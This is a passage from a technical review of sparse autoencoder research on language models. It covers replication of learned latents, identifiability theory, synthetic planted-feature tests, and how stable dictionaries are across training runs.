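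Latents with similar activations often had much less similar output weights on the vocabulary, though latents that fire on the same tokens should also have the same effects. For the Arabic latent and its match, these weights had a correlation of only 0.23. The most extreme case is a pair that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their output weights are negatively correlated. Both latents strongly increase the probability of the full stop that comes next, and their weights on all other tokens look like noise. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to interference from superposition. Random effects on tokens that were already very unlikely may do little harm to the network's predictions.

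To focus on effects that matter for prediction, Bricken et al. multiplied each latent's activation by its weight on the token that actually came next. Pairs of latents with similar activations also tended to be similar on this measure, so the two networks seem to use matching latents to predict the same tokens.

The two transformers had the same design and learned from the same data, so agreement between them is the easiest kind to achieve. Bricken and colleagues also point to matches with less similar models. They had previously found neurons for base64, hexadecimal and text in capitals in models with the SoLU activation function, and the smallest dictionary here has latents for all three. These parallels are encouraging, but they are individual examples and don't show how many latents have a counterpart elsewhere.

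Bricken and colleagues remained agnostic about whether networks are really composed of features, but they thought the agreement between the transformers suggested that features have some existence beyond a single model. The agreement shows that the method produces repeatable results. This could be because the networks share the same basic units, or because the method groups similar activations in the same way whatever the units are. The median of 0.72 also leaves many latents without a close match, which Bricken and colleagues say could reflect different ways of splitting the same features or real differences between the networks.

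### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda replicated the work outside Anthropic, using an open one-layer model with GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. He concluded that the core results held up. A significant fraction of the latents were interpretable, including one for words in title case and one for the phrase "and I". His replication is stronger evidence for the method than for the particular latents Bricken et al. reported, because he studied a different model.

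More than half of the latents in Nanda's dictionary fired rarely. These latents shared an encoder direction but not a decoder direction. Nanda tried to remove this ultra-low-frequency cluster by training an autoencoder whose encoder could not use the shared direction, but a new cluster formed around a different direction.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offered an explanation a few months later. Some latents never learn a useful output direction, so they increase the loss whenever they fire. Training then pushes their weights towards zero on all but a small group of neurons that are only weakly active across the dataset. Because the autoencoder subtracts a shared bias from its input, the encoder receives an almost constant value from each of these neurons. If that value is always about −0.1, a weight of 3 adds −0.3 to the latent's sum on every token, which has the same effect as lowering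 the latent's own bias by 0.3. Training therefore pushes all the useless latents towards the same weights to stop them from firing.

This would also explain why Nanda found the same direction when he retrained from different starting weights. Both autoencoders learned from the same language model, with the same weakly active neurons. The direction would then reflect something about the model, as Nanda suspected, but not a feature of the text. Anthropic presented this as a potential account, supported by some checks on larger models, and asked readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting. If it is right, the cluster is a reason for caution about treating agreement between transformers as evidence of true features, because a direction can recur from run to run without being a feature.

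### What the two papers add to each other

The most obvious limitation of the study by Bricken and colleagues is that its model had only one layer. Cunningham and colleagues found interpretable latents in models with 6 and 24 layers, which Bricken and colleagues cite as a reason to expect their own results to generalise. Cunningham and colleagues also compared latents with PCA and ICA, while Bricken and colleagues compared them mainly with neurons, which are easier to outperform. In addition, Cunningham and colleagues used patching to measure how few latents it takes to change a particular answer, and they traced causes from one layer's latents to the next, which is impossible in a one-layer model.

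Bricken and colleagues trained an MLP dictionary with many more live latents than neurons, which the other team had struggled to do. They used at least 160 times as many activation vectors as the other team, replaced dead latents during training, and left the encoder and decoder weights untied. They also studied a shallower network with a different activation function, so we cannot tell from comparing the two papers which of these differences mattered. Their human ratings covered weak activations as well as strong ones, and they used a second transformer to test repeatability across networks.

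The two papers' measures of lost information are not comparable. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream, which affects everything the model has computed up to that point, whereas Bricken and colleagues replaced an MLP's activations, which affects only what that MLP adds. We therefore can't use the rise in perplexity or the loss recovered to judge which dictionary was more complete.

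Both teams also used an L1 penalty to choose among possible dictionaries. Both found the resulting latents interpretable, which is useful evidence that the method works in more than one setting. This agreement cannot show that sparsity identifies the network's own features, because a penalty that wrongly merges features would do so in both studies.

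## When can the true features be recovered?

Whether sparsity picks out a network's own features is partly a mathematical question. Features are *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one set of features, apart from trivial differences such as their order. An algorithm can still fail to find that set, so researchers also test sparse autoencoders on synthetic data built from known features.

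### If we know the directions

Suppose we already know every feature direction and only need to find which features are active on a token. This problem is called *sparse coding*. If the directions are the columns of a matrix $D$ and the strengths are a list $z$, the activation vector is $Dz$. Two different lists $z$ and $z'$ produce the same vector only if $D(z - z') = 0$. If each list has at most $m$ non-zero entries, their difference has at most $2m$. So two such lists can produce the same vector only if some group of at most $2m$ directions, each multiplied by a non-zero weight, sums to zero.

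The *spark* of a dictionary is the size of the smallest group that can cancel:

$$\mathrm{spark}(D) = \min\{\lVert v \rVert_0 : Dv = 0,\ v \neq 0\}$$

Here $\lVert v \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in $v$. As Wang and colleagues explain, if $\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2m$, no vector has more than one description with at most $m$ active features.

For the three directions at 120 degrees, $f_1 + f_2 + f_3 = 0$, so the spark is 3 and the condition holds only for $m = 1$. With two active features, $f_1 + f_2$ equals $-f_3$. The earlier decoder could handle two active features only because it also relied on strengths never being negative.

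Any $d + 1$ directions in $d$ dimensions can cancel, so the spark is at most $d + 1$. Random directions almost always reach this maximum. In 512 dimensions, that would allow up to 256 active features, however many directions the dictionary contains. But the spark only rules out two descriptions giving exactly the same vector. Two very different descriptions could still give almost the same vector, and even a small reconstruction error would then make it impossible to choose between them.

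The *restricted isometry property* also rules out near ties. It requires that, for some small $\delta$ and every sufficiently sparse $z$,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

This means that any small group of directions must behave almost as if they were perpendicular. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) need only the lower bound, $\lVert Dv \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every $v$ with at most $2m$ non-zero entries. If $\gamma = 0.5$, two descriptions whose vectors are 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.2 in their strengths. Random directions are very likely to satisfy this bound if the space has enough dimensions, and the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

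Nobody can check the property directly for a large dictionary, because 4,096 directions contain about $10^{96}$ groups of 40. The *mutual coherence*, the largest absolute dot product between any two directions, is easier to compute. Suppose it is at most 0.1. If a weighted sum of directions is zero, the other directions must offset the one with the largest weight, and each can offset at most a tenth of it. The sum must therefore include at least 11 directions, which guarantees unique descriptions with up to five active features. This guarantee is much weaker than the one the spark gives for random directions.

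Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries fail badly without such a condition. Even if an autoencoder learned one of these dictionaries perfectly in every training run, different runs could assign different active latents to the same vectors and reconstruct them equally accurately.

### If the directions are also unknown

A network's feature directions are unknown, so we must find both the dictionary and the strengths. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) groups the classical requirements into two. The dictionary must satisfy a condition like the spark condition, and the strengths must vary enough across the data. If both hold, the features can be recovered except for their order and scale. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result without assuming any probability distribution for the strengths. The result requires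 that each data point contain few features, that the feature directions be nearly perpendicular, and that each feature's average strength when present be large enough.

The variety requirement fails if two features always fire together. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_1 f_1 + z_2 f_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\, f_1 + z_2\,(f_2 - \lambda f_1)$$

The right side has a different second direction, but the same number of active features on the same tokens, and no strength is negative. Every value of $\lambda$ fits the data equally well, so more of the same data doesn't help. We need text in which one feature appears without the other.

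The same equation applies to the earlier example in which feature 1 marks computer code and feature 2 marks Python. We can recover $f_1$ from code in other languages, but since Python never appears without code, the second direction could be $f_2$ or $f_2$ minus some amount of $f_1$. Both versions fire on the same tokens. For hierarchies like this, Peng and colleagues therefore guarantee only that a good enough dictionary has latents that fire when the parent and child features are active, not that those latents have the true features' directions.

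Even this guarantee holds only if the child feature is stronger than its parent on some inputs. If both features always have strength 0 or 1, then $\lambda = -1$ also works. On Python, the strength of the code latent becomes $1 - 1 = 0$, and the Python latent writes $f_1 + f_2$. This solution, called feature absorption, reconstructs the data exactly.

### What a rival dictionary would need

Earlier uniqueness theorems compared the true dictionary with others of the same size and sparsity. Theorem 1 of Peng and colleagues lets both vary. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features out of $M$, that strengths are never negative, and that the directions satisfy the lower bound above. They also assume that the strengths are *rich*, meaning that every combination of $K$ features occurs on some input and that the strengths within each combination vary so freely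 that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all.

Now take any other dictionary that satisfies the lower bound and reproduces every vector exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that

- it needs at least $K$ active directions on some input, whatever its size;
- if it has $M$ directions, it sometimes needs more than $K$; and
- if it has fewer than $M$ directions, it sometimes needs at least $2K$.

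For example, if a network has 10,000 features with at most 20 active at a time, an exact dictionary of 9,999 directions must sometimes use 40 or more at once. A dictionary with more than 10,000 directions could still use at most 20, but it would be larger than necessary.

They compare this to a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space in the dictionary until the person needs to describe a tree alone. That takes two words, "sidewalktree" and a new word meaning "no sidewalk", where "tree" would have been enough.

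The proof links each true direction to the rival directions needed to rebuild it. By Hall's theorem, each true direction can be paired with a different rival direction if every group of true directions is linked to at least as many rival directions. Peng and colleagues show that this condition holds whenever the rival uses fewer than $2K$ directions at a time, so the rival must have at least $M$ directions.

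All of this assumes that such a sparse decomposition exists, which Peng and colleagues say the theorem doesn't prove. They add that one could take the theorem's strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, because sparse autoencoders trained in different settings learn different latents.

The richness assumption is also hard to accept literally, because some combinations of features never occur. For example, a token cannot be both "the" and an apostrophe, and Python cannot occur without code. Autoencoders don't reproduce language models' activation vectors exactly either.

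The second theorem in the same paper allows for approximate reconstruction and for dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all but the $m$ most common features. A dictionary of $m$ directions recovers every feature with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. The dictionary must have the correct sparsity and an error within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. Each feature must also appear often enough without each of the others.

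This guarantee is modest. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, a dictionary of 10,000 directions is guaranteed to recover on the order of 100 features. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger proportion in simulations. They also derived predictions about dictionaries of different sizes and tested them on real embedding models.

### What the L1 penalty favours

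Peng and colleagues limit the number of active directions, whereas both 2023 papers penalised total activation. This difference changes which dictionary is best. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty must satisfy, whatever process produced the data. Under these conditions, an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that fires only when another does, unless the two have the same direction. So it can't have one latent that fires on all code and another, with a different direction, that fires only on Python.

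This is compatible with the result that large dictionaries recover both parent and child features, because the two results depend on different penalties. Merging the latents lowers the L1 penalty even when there is room for both, while a fixed limit gives no benefit for using fewer latents than it allows. The choice of penalty can therefore determine whether the best dictionary includes a true feature.

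The L1 penalty is safer for features that vary independently. Dorrell also finds that the penalty can preserve mutually exclusive categories, such as mammals and fish, especially if each category is absent at least half the time.

Adding latents does not necessarily bring an L1 dictionary closer to the network's features. One latent pointing straight at a vector needs less total activation than two that add up to it, as with the merged features earlier, so an optimal dictionary with enough latents can give every data point its own latent. This splitting can stop earlier if many points lie along the same rays. Dorrell trained 30 latents on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data, and only four became active, one for each arm.

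Dorrell also checked an existing autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI language model. No pair among about 3,700 latents violated the optimality conditions on the kind of text used in training, although some pairs did on French, German and computer code. This suggests that the dictionary suits its training data, but it isn't evidence that the latents are true features, because a dictionary with merged or absorbed features can satisfy the same conditions.

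### Can a simple encoder read the features?

A dictionary can have the right directions while its encoder computes the wrong strengths. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study this in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, using an autoencoder with tied weights, no bias and no L1 penalty. They assume no two feature directions have a positive dot product. If features are so rare that two are almost never active together, the ReLU removes all the interference and the best autoencoder recovers every feature exactly.

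Recovery fails when more features are active. In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features with directions at 120 degrees to each other have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An encoder with exactly the right directions computes 0.3 for the first feature, 0 for the second and −0.3 for the third. After the ReLU, only the first remains, at less than half its true strength. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to coordinates that mix many features, and report that this makes the latents more monosemantic.

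Their assumption about dot products is very restrictive. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ such directions, so 512 dimensions could hold 1,024 of them but not 4,096. Even the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found violates this assumption, because neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31. Leaving out the L1 penalty also matters, because without it a wide enough ReLU autoencoder can copy its input, whatever the true directions are. The theorem explains one easy case, but we can't use it to predict what happens in a wide dictionary for a language model.

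The classical guarantees assume an exact or nearly exact solution to the sparse coding problem, so they may not apply if the usual encoder is as limited as Nelson and colleagues suspect. Their paper cites Gregor and LeCun (2010), who found such a simple encoder inadequate even with a fixed, known dictionary and the correct answers available for training.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on vectors built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with about 40 active in each vector. The planted strengths could be positive or negative, so the autoencoder also allowed both signs. After matching, dictionaries from different training runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.94. But the sets of active latents that two runs assigned to the same vector overlapped by only 49 percent (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either). The overlap rose to 91 percent when the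 researchers kept the dictionaries but used orthogonal matching pursuit instead of the encoder to find the strengths, so most of the disagreement came from the encoder.

They then used an encoder that revises its estimate over five steps. The overlap rose to 99.7 percent, dictionary similarity rose to 0.999, and the reconstruction error fell almost to zero. These scores compare training runs with one another, not with the planted features. Still, several runs are unlikely to reach the same nearly perfect sparse reconstruction unless they have found the planted dictionary.

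Standard TopK did much worse, with an average similarity of 0.61 between dictionaries, partly because of the test's design. Its latents could only have positive strengths, so it needed two for each planted direction but had room for one.

A stronger encoder also has risks. In *SynthSAEBench*, autoencoders that choose latents one at a time by matching pursuit explained more variance as superposition increased, probably because they were fitting the interference between features. Bricken and colleagues had a similar worry when they chose a weak encoder.

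### The first tests with planted features

Conjecture's 2022 interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which both 2023 papers credit, described the first of these tests in the recent work on language models. The researchers built artificial activation vectors from known features and trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty to reconstruct them. To their surprise, the autoencoder recovered the features.

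In *Minor sparse coding update*, slides from early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge measured success by finding each planted feature's highest cosine similarity with any learned direction, then averaging these values. They repeated this for many dictionary sizes and penalties.

Later tests on harder data gave worse results. Wang and colleagues planted 100 features in 80 dimensions, with five active in each vector and some features far more common than others. Random directions in 80 dimensions have a spark of 81, well above the required 10, so each vector had only one description with five or fewer features. Yet the directions learned by a standard TopK autoencoder had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with the planted directions they were matched to.

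Their own ordered autoencoder, an extension of the Matryoshka design, reached 0.81. Both designs left some reconstruction error. The planted dictionary would have left none, so neither design had found the best solution, which means that identifiability was not the obstacle. The ordered design had no clear advantage in a second synthetic experiment, where its dictionaries were about as consistent as those of the other designs.

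### Good reconstruction without recovery

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a harder test. Earlier synthetic studies typically had only about twice as many latents as dimensions, but autoencoders for language models often have at least 32 times as many. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, independently, with strengths mostly between 0.6 and 1.6. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so they were given the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

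In one version, every feature was active on 0.625 percent of the vectors. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, to imitate the long tail of rare latents in language models.

| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful designs still had an explained variance of about 0.67, even though one of them, BatchTopK, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. With unequal frequencies, all four designs had an explained variance of 0.71, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. Explained variance therefore did not indicate which dictionary was closer to the true features.

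Korznikov and colleagues attribute the success of TopK to its strict limit on every vector, which leaves fewer other solutions that training could reach. This is plausible because BatchTopK differs mainly in applying the limit to a whole batch, but they did not test the explanation separately.

A wrong dictionary can reconstruct well because there are so many directions to choose from. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. That direction accounts for $0.35^2$, or about 12 percent, of the vector's squared length. If an algorithm adds 20 directions one at a time, and each accounts for 12 percent of what remains, the unexplained share falls to $0.88^{20}$, or about 8 percent. A dictionary unrelated to the planted features could therefore explain roughly 92 percent of the squared length if a good search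 algorithm chose the latents. An autoencoder's encoder is much worse at choosing latents, but training can also adapt the autoencoder's directions to the data.

When some features occur more often than others, it is even easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct well while missing most features. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of feature activity. An autoencoder can learn those, approximate the rest crudely, and still get a respectable reconstruction score. Korznikov and colleagues found that all four autoencoder designs recovered mainly the most common features.

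TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features, but the most common 43 percent account for about 99 percent of the activity, so the result is better than it sounds if we care more about typical vectors than about recovering every feature. However, if TopK learned the directions behind nearly all the activity, its explained variance should have been well above 0.71. Much of the remaining error probably came from the encoder misidentifying which features were active.

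A rough calculation shows why this is difficult. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.1 in size. The reading for an absent feature is the sum of 20 such overlaps with random signs, one for each feature present, so its typical size is $0.1 \times \sqrt{20}$, or 0.45. On this estimate, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features would give a reading above 1, the typical strength of a feature that is present. An encoder that simply took dot products would therefore produce more strong false readings than there are true features, even if all its directions were correct.

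### An autoencoder that was barely sparse

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, examined the older design, a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty. The experiment followed a protocol from Lionel Levine's research agenda. It used 256 planted features in 64 dimensions, with at most eight active on average. Some features were nested in pairs, so that the child never fired without its parent. Levine proves that in a case with two features, the best dictionary merges them, so the experiment was meant to test when training recovers nested features and when it merges them.

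None of Plascencia's 200 training runs found a separate latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 for every feature, and none produced a latent that met the definition of a merger. In each setting, an average of at most 3.6 percent of the features had such a match, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. Doubling the training time in the best-aligned setting with 256 latents hardly changed the result. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure also produced no full recoveries or mergers, although a third of them had only 128 latents and could not have recovered all 256 features.

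The autoencoders reconstructed so well because they were not very sparse. Between about 75 and 123 of the 256 latents were active on a typical vector, and 64 perpendicular directions would have been enough to describe any vector exactly. Plascencia counted latents as active even when their activations were as small as $10^{-8}$, so the number that mattered may have been lower. Increasing the sparsity penalty improved the directions up to a point, then made them worse.

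The result is narrower than the number of runs suggests, because all the runs used one planted dictionary and a plain autoencoder, without the resampling or auxiliary loss that researchers normally add to keep latents alive. Using 512 latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1 to 3.6 percent at the same penalty, so still more latents might do better. Plascencia doesn't claim that recovery is impossible, but the experiment shows that we can't assume a trained autoencoder has reached the solution proved to be best, whether that solution separates the features or merges them.

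### How realistic are planted features?

These tests give different results partly because some are harder than others. If directions are random and strengths are close to 1, the typical interference when reading one feature is the square root of the ratio of active features to dimensions. The last row of the table applies this formula to autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

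| Data | Dimensions | Features or latents | Active at once | Typical interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | 768 | 4,096 | 40 | 0.23 |
| Wang and colleagues | 80 | 100 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | up to 8 | 0.35 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, synthetic | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 80–320 | 0.19–0.37 |

By this measure, the 3,200-feature test is harder than the language model, though the researchers chose the sparsity for Gemma and nobody knows how many of Gemma's features are really active. Interference is also not the only difficulty. The standard autoencoder did badly in the test by Wang and colleagues despite low interference, perhaps because many planted strengths were close to zero and some features were rare.

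Feature directions in a trained network are unlikely to be random, and the features are not independent. Training should discourage harmful overlap between features that often occur together, which would make them easier to separate. But related features may also point in similar directions, as the base64 latents did, and features such as code and Python form hierarchies, both of which would make recovery harder. So we can't conclude that an autoencoder for a language model recovers 8 or 43 percent of the model's features. But high explained variance is not enough to show recovery, since it did not indicate recovery even when the autoencoders had the right size and sparsity.

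*SynthSAEBench* includes some of the missing structure. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the benchmark's main dataset has 16,384 planted features, many of them in hierarchies, and the test autoencoders have only 4,096 latents. They therefore cannot recover every feature, which is probably also true of autoencoders for large language models. One score is the average cosine similarity between latents and the planted directions matched with them. Another, F1, measures how well the tokens on which a latent fires agree with those on which its best-matching feature is active.

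These two scores can move in opposite directions. When *SynthSAEBench* made feature strengths more variable, the directions became more accurate in every autoencoder, but F1 fell. Strong activations make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference. A latent can therefore have nearly the right direction but not reliably show when its feature is present.

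## Do other runs, larger dictionaries and other settings find the same features?

A language model has no planted features to check a dictionary against, but researchers can compare dictionaries with each other. If the network has one correct set of features and training finds it, two autoencoders trained on the same activation vectors should learn the same latents. If they don't, at least one autoencoder is wrong or incomplete.

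As with the two 2023 papers, agreement is not enough to show that latents are true features, because a penalty that wrongly merges features can do so in every run. Latents can also be true features even when dictionaries disagree. Suppose a network has 100,000 features, and each of two dictionaries uses its 10,000 latents to recover a random tenth of them. Every latent would be a true feature, but only about 10 percent of those in one dictionary would also appear in the other. Low agreement is therefore stronger evidence that a dictionary is incomplete than that any single latent in it is not a true feature.

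### Matching one dictionary to another

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers comparing two dictionaries first have to work out which latents correspond. Most compare decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest method matches each latent to the most similar one in the other dictionary, so several latents can be matched to the same one. The alternative is the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can find efficiently.

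The two methods can disagree. Suppose latents $a_1$ and $a_2$ have these similarities to $b_1$ and $b_2$:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $a_2$ | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The simple method pairs both with $b_1$. The one-to-one method pairs $a_2$ with $b_2$, because 0.9 + 0.3 is more than 0.8 + 0.1. This makes $a_2$ look like a latent with no real counterpart. The choice of method rarely matters, though. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98 percent.

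The threshold for a match matters more. Most of these studies count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Two unrelated directions in several hundred dimensions almost never come that close by chance. But at this threshold, one direction accounts for only 49 percent of the other's squared length, so about half of what one latent adds to the activations can be missing from its match.

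### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed, which sets the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other autoencoder, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents for the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared.

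Most latents had either a close counterpart or nothing similar. One latent without a counterpart fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more autoencoders, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. This unmatched share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

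Autoencoders agreed less when they had more latents or allowed more to be active at once, and agreed more when trained for longer. On GPT-2, those with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. These differences help explain why earlier GPT-2 studies, which used ReLU autoencoders with smaller dictionaries, found over 90 percent of latents in common. Shared starting weights can also inflate agreement. Google DeepMind used a single seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, so matches between dictionaries for neighbouring layers may partly reflect their shared starting weights.

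Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a universal list of the features a model uses. They attribute the disagreement between runs to the loss function, which has many local optima, or solutions that no small adjustment can improve. The starting weights determine which one training reaches. Even if this explanation is right, there could still be a correct dictionary that most runs miss, as in the synthetic test by Wang and colleagues.

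### What the unstable latents contribute

With enough runs, researchers can measure the stability of each latent. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For every latent in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a similar decoder direction. The average was about 75 percent. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. By these definitions, 52 percent of latents were stable and 10 percent were unstable.

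These figures look much better than the 42 percent for Pythia, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match. The two studies also used different models, layers and dictionary sizes.

The stable latents contributed more to the reconstruction than the unstable ones. They fired on an average of 0.44 percent of tokens, compared with 0.18 percent for the unstable latents. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents from the reconstruction for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still reduced explained variance and worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions far more. The unstable latents also tended to have more superficial triggers. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic explanations, compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

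Stable latents aren't necessarily the true ones. Training tends to find a latent in every run if it greatly reduces the reconstruction error, whether it is a single feature or a mixture, but may miss a true feature that is rare or weak because learning it reduces the error much less.

Some of the instability may come from runs describing the same part of the space with different directions. For example, one run might describe a three-dimensional region with latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with latents along

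$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2).$$

The latents within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same space, but the highest similarity between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is 0.67. At a threshold of 0.7, no latents would match between the two runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The space that unstable latents occupied in one run was a good approximation of the space they occupied in another, even though the individual directions differed. But that space was large, so agreement about it still leaves many possibilities for the individual directions. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents occupied 59 to 65 percent of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, or more than 450, compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones.

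Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data in which this kind of ambiguity was certain to arise. Of 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, and the latents matched them poorly, although these features were just as real as the others. So instability in a language model doesn't prove that no underlying features exist. Gerasimov and colleagues say their experiment shows one possible cause of instability but doesn't establish that every unstable latent has it.

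Stability depends on what the network has learned, not just on the autoencoder's design. Repeating the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights sharply reduced the share of stable latents, leaving most latents unstable.

### Stability and accuracy can pull apart

The choice of autoencoder makes a large difference, as Gerasimov and colleagues found when they compared designs on the same layer of GPT-2.

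| Design | Average L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

The oldest design, a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, is by far the most repeatable across runs, but it reconstructs least accurately. Its repeatability is weak evidence that its latents are closer to the true features, because a plain ReLU autoencoder recovered hardly any of the planted features in Plascencia's experiment. The L1 penalty may lead different runs to the same distorted latents.

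Gerasimov and colleagues also found a way to make TopK dictionaries more repeatable. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. The training made some latents less stable again, which suggests that directions found in only a few runs can still be useful for reconstruction.

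More training data continues to improve agreement between autoencoders long after it stops improving reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction at the smaller sizes was often close to the reference, but on Gemma 2 2B the share of BatchTopK latents that met the strict test of Paulo and Belrose rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 17 percent at 25 million and 29 percent at 50 million. With a ReLU autoencoder, the share rose from 28 to 47 percent.

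A looser test, requiring only that a latent's encoder and decoder directions lead to the same partner in the reference dictionary, would have given a much more favourable result. Even at 5 million tokens, 67 percent of the BatchTopK latents would have passed. But the paired latents can be quite different. In one ReLU pair, the smaller run's latent fired on medical topics and its partner on mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data leads to full agreement if the features are identifiable and training reaches the best solution. Otherwise, more data may not be enough. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens in GPT-2, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent.

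### Crowded latents come back more often

Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. They worked mainly with Pythia-70M and TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents. The best single predictor was *crowding*, the average similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, they could identify the stable one from crowding about 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent from firing frequency. A combination of six measurements reached 87 percent.

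The latents that reappeared across runs were the ones in crowded regions, which surprised the researchers. They had expected every run to have to find an isolated latent, whereas in a crowded region training could settle on any of many similar directions.

A latent in a dense region might only appear to recur, because the region is likely to contain some direction within the threshold. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. At 64 and 128 active latents per token, the median correlation between matched latents' activations was 0.90, while the correlation for the second-best match was near zero. This shows that the recurring latents were specific counterparts, not just nearby directions.

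They also found that stability fell sharply between 128 and 256 active latents per token. At the end of training, 64 percent of latents were stable when 64 were active per token, 56 percent when 128 were, and only about 3 percent when 256 were. Describing a 512-dimensional vector with 256 active latents is hardly sparse. Most latents in that dictionary rarely or never fired, but even among the rest, only about 16 percent were stable.

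### Does a matched latent have the same effect?

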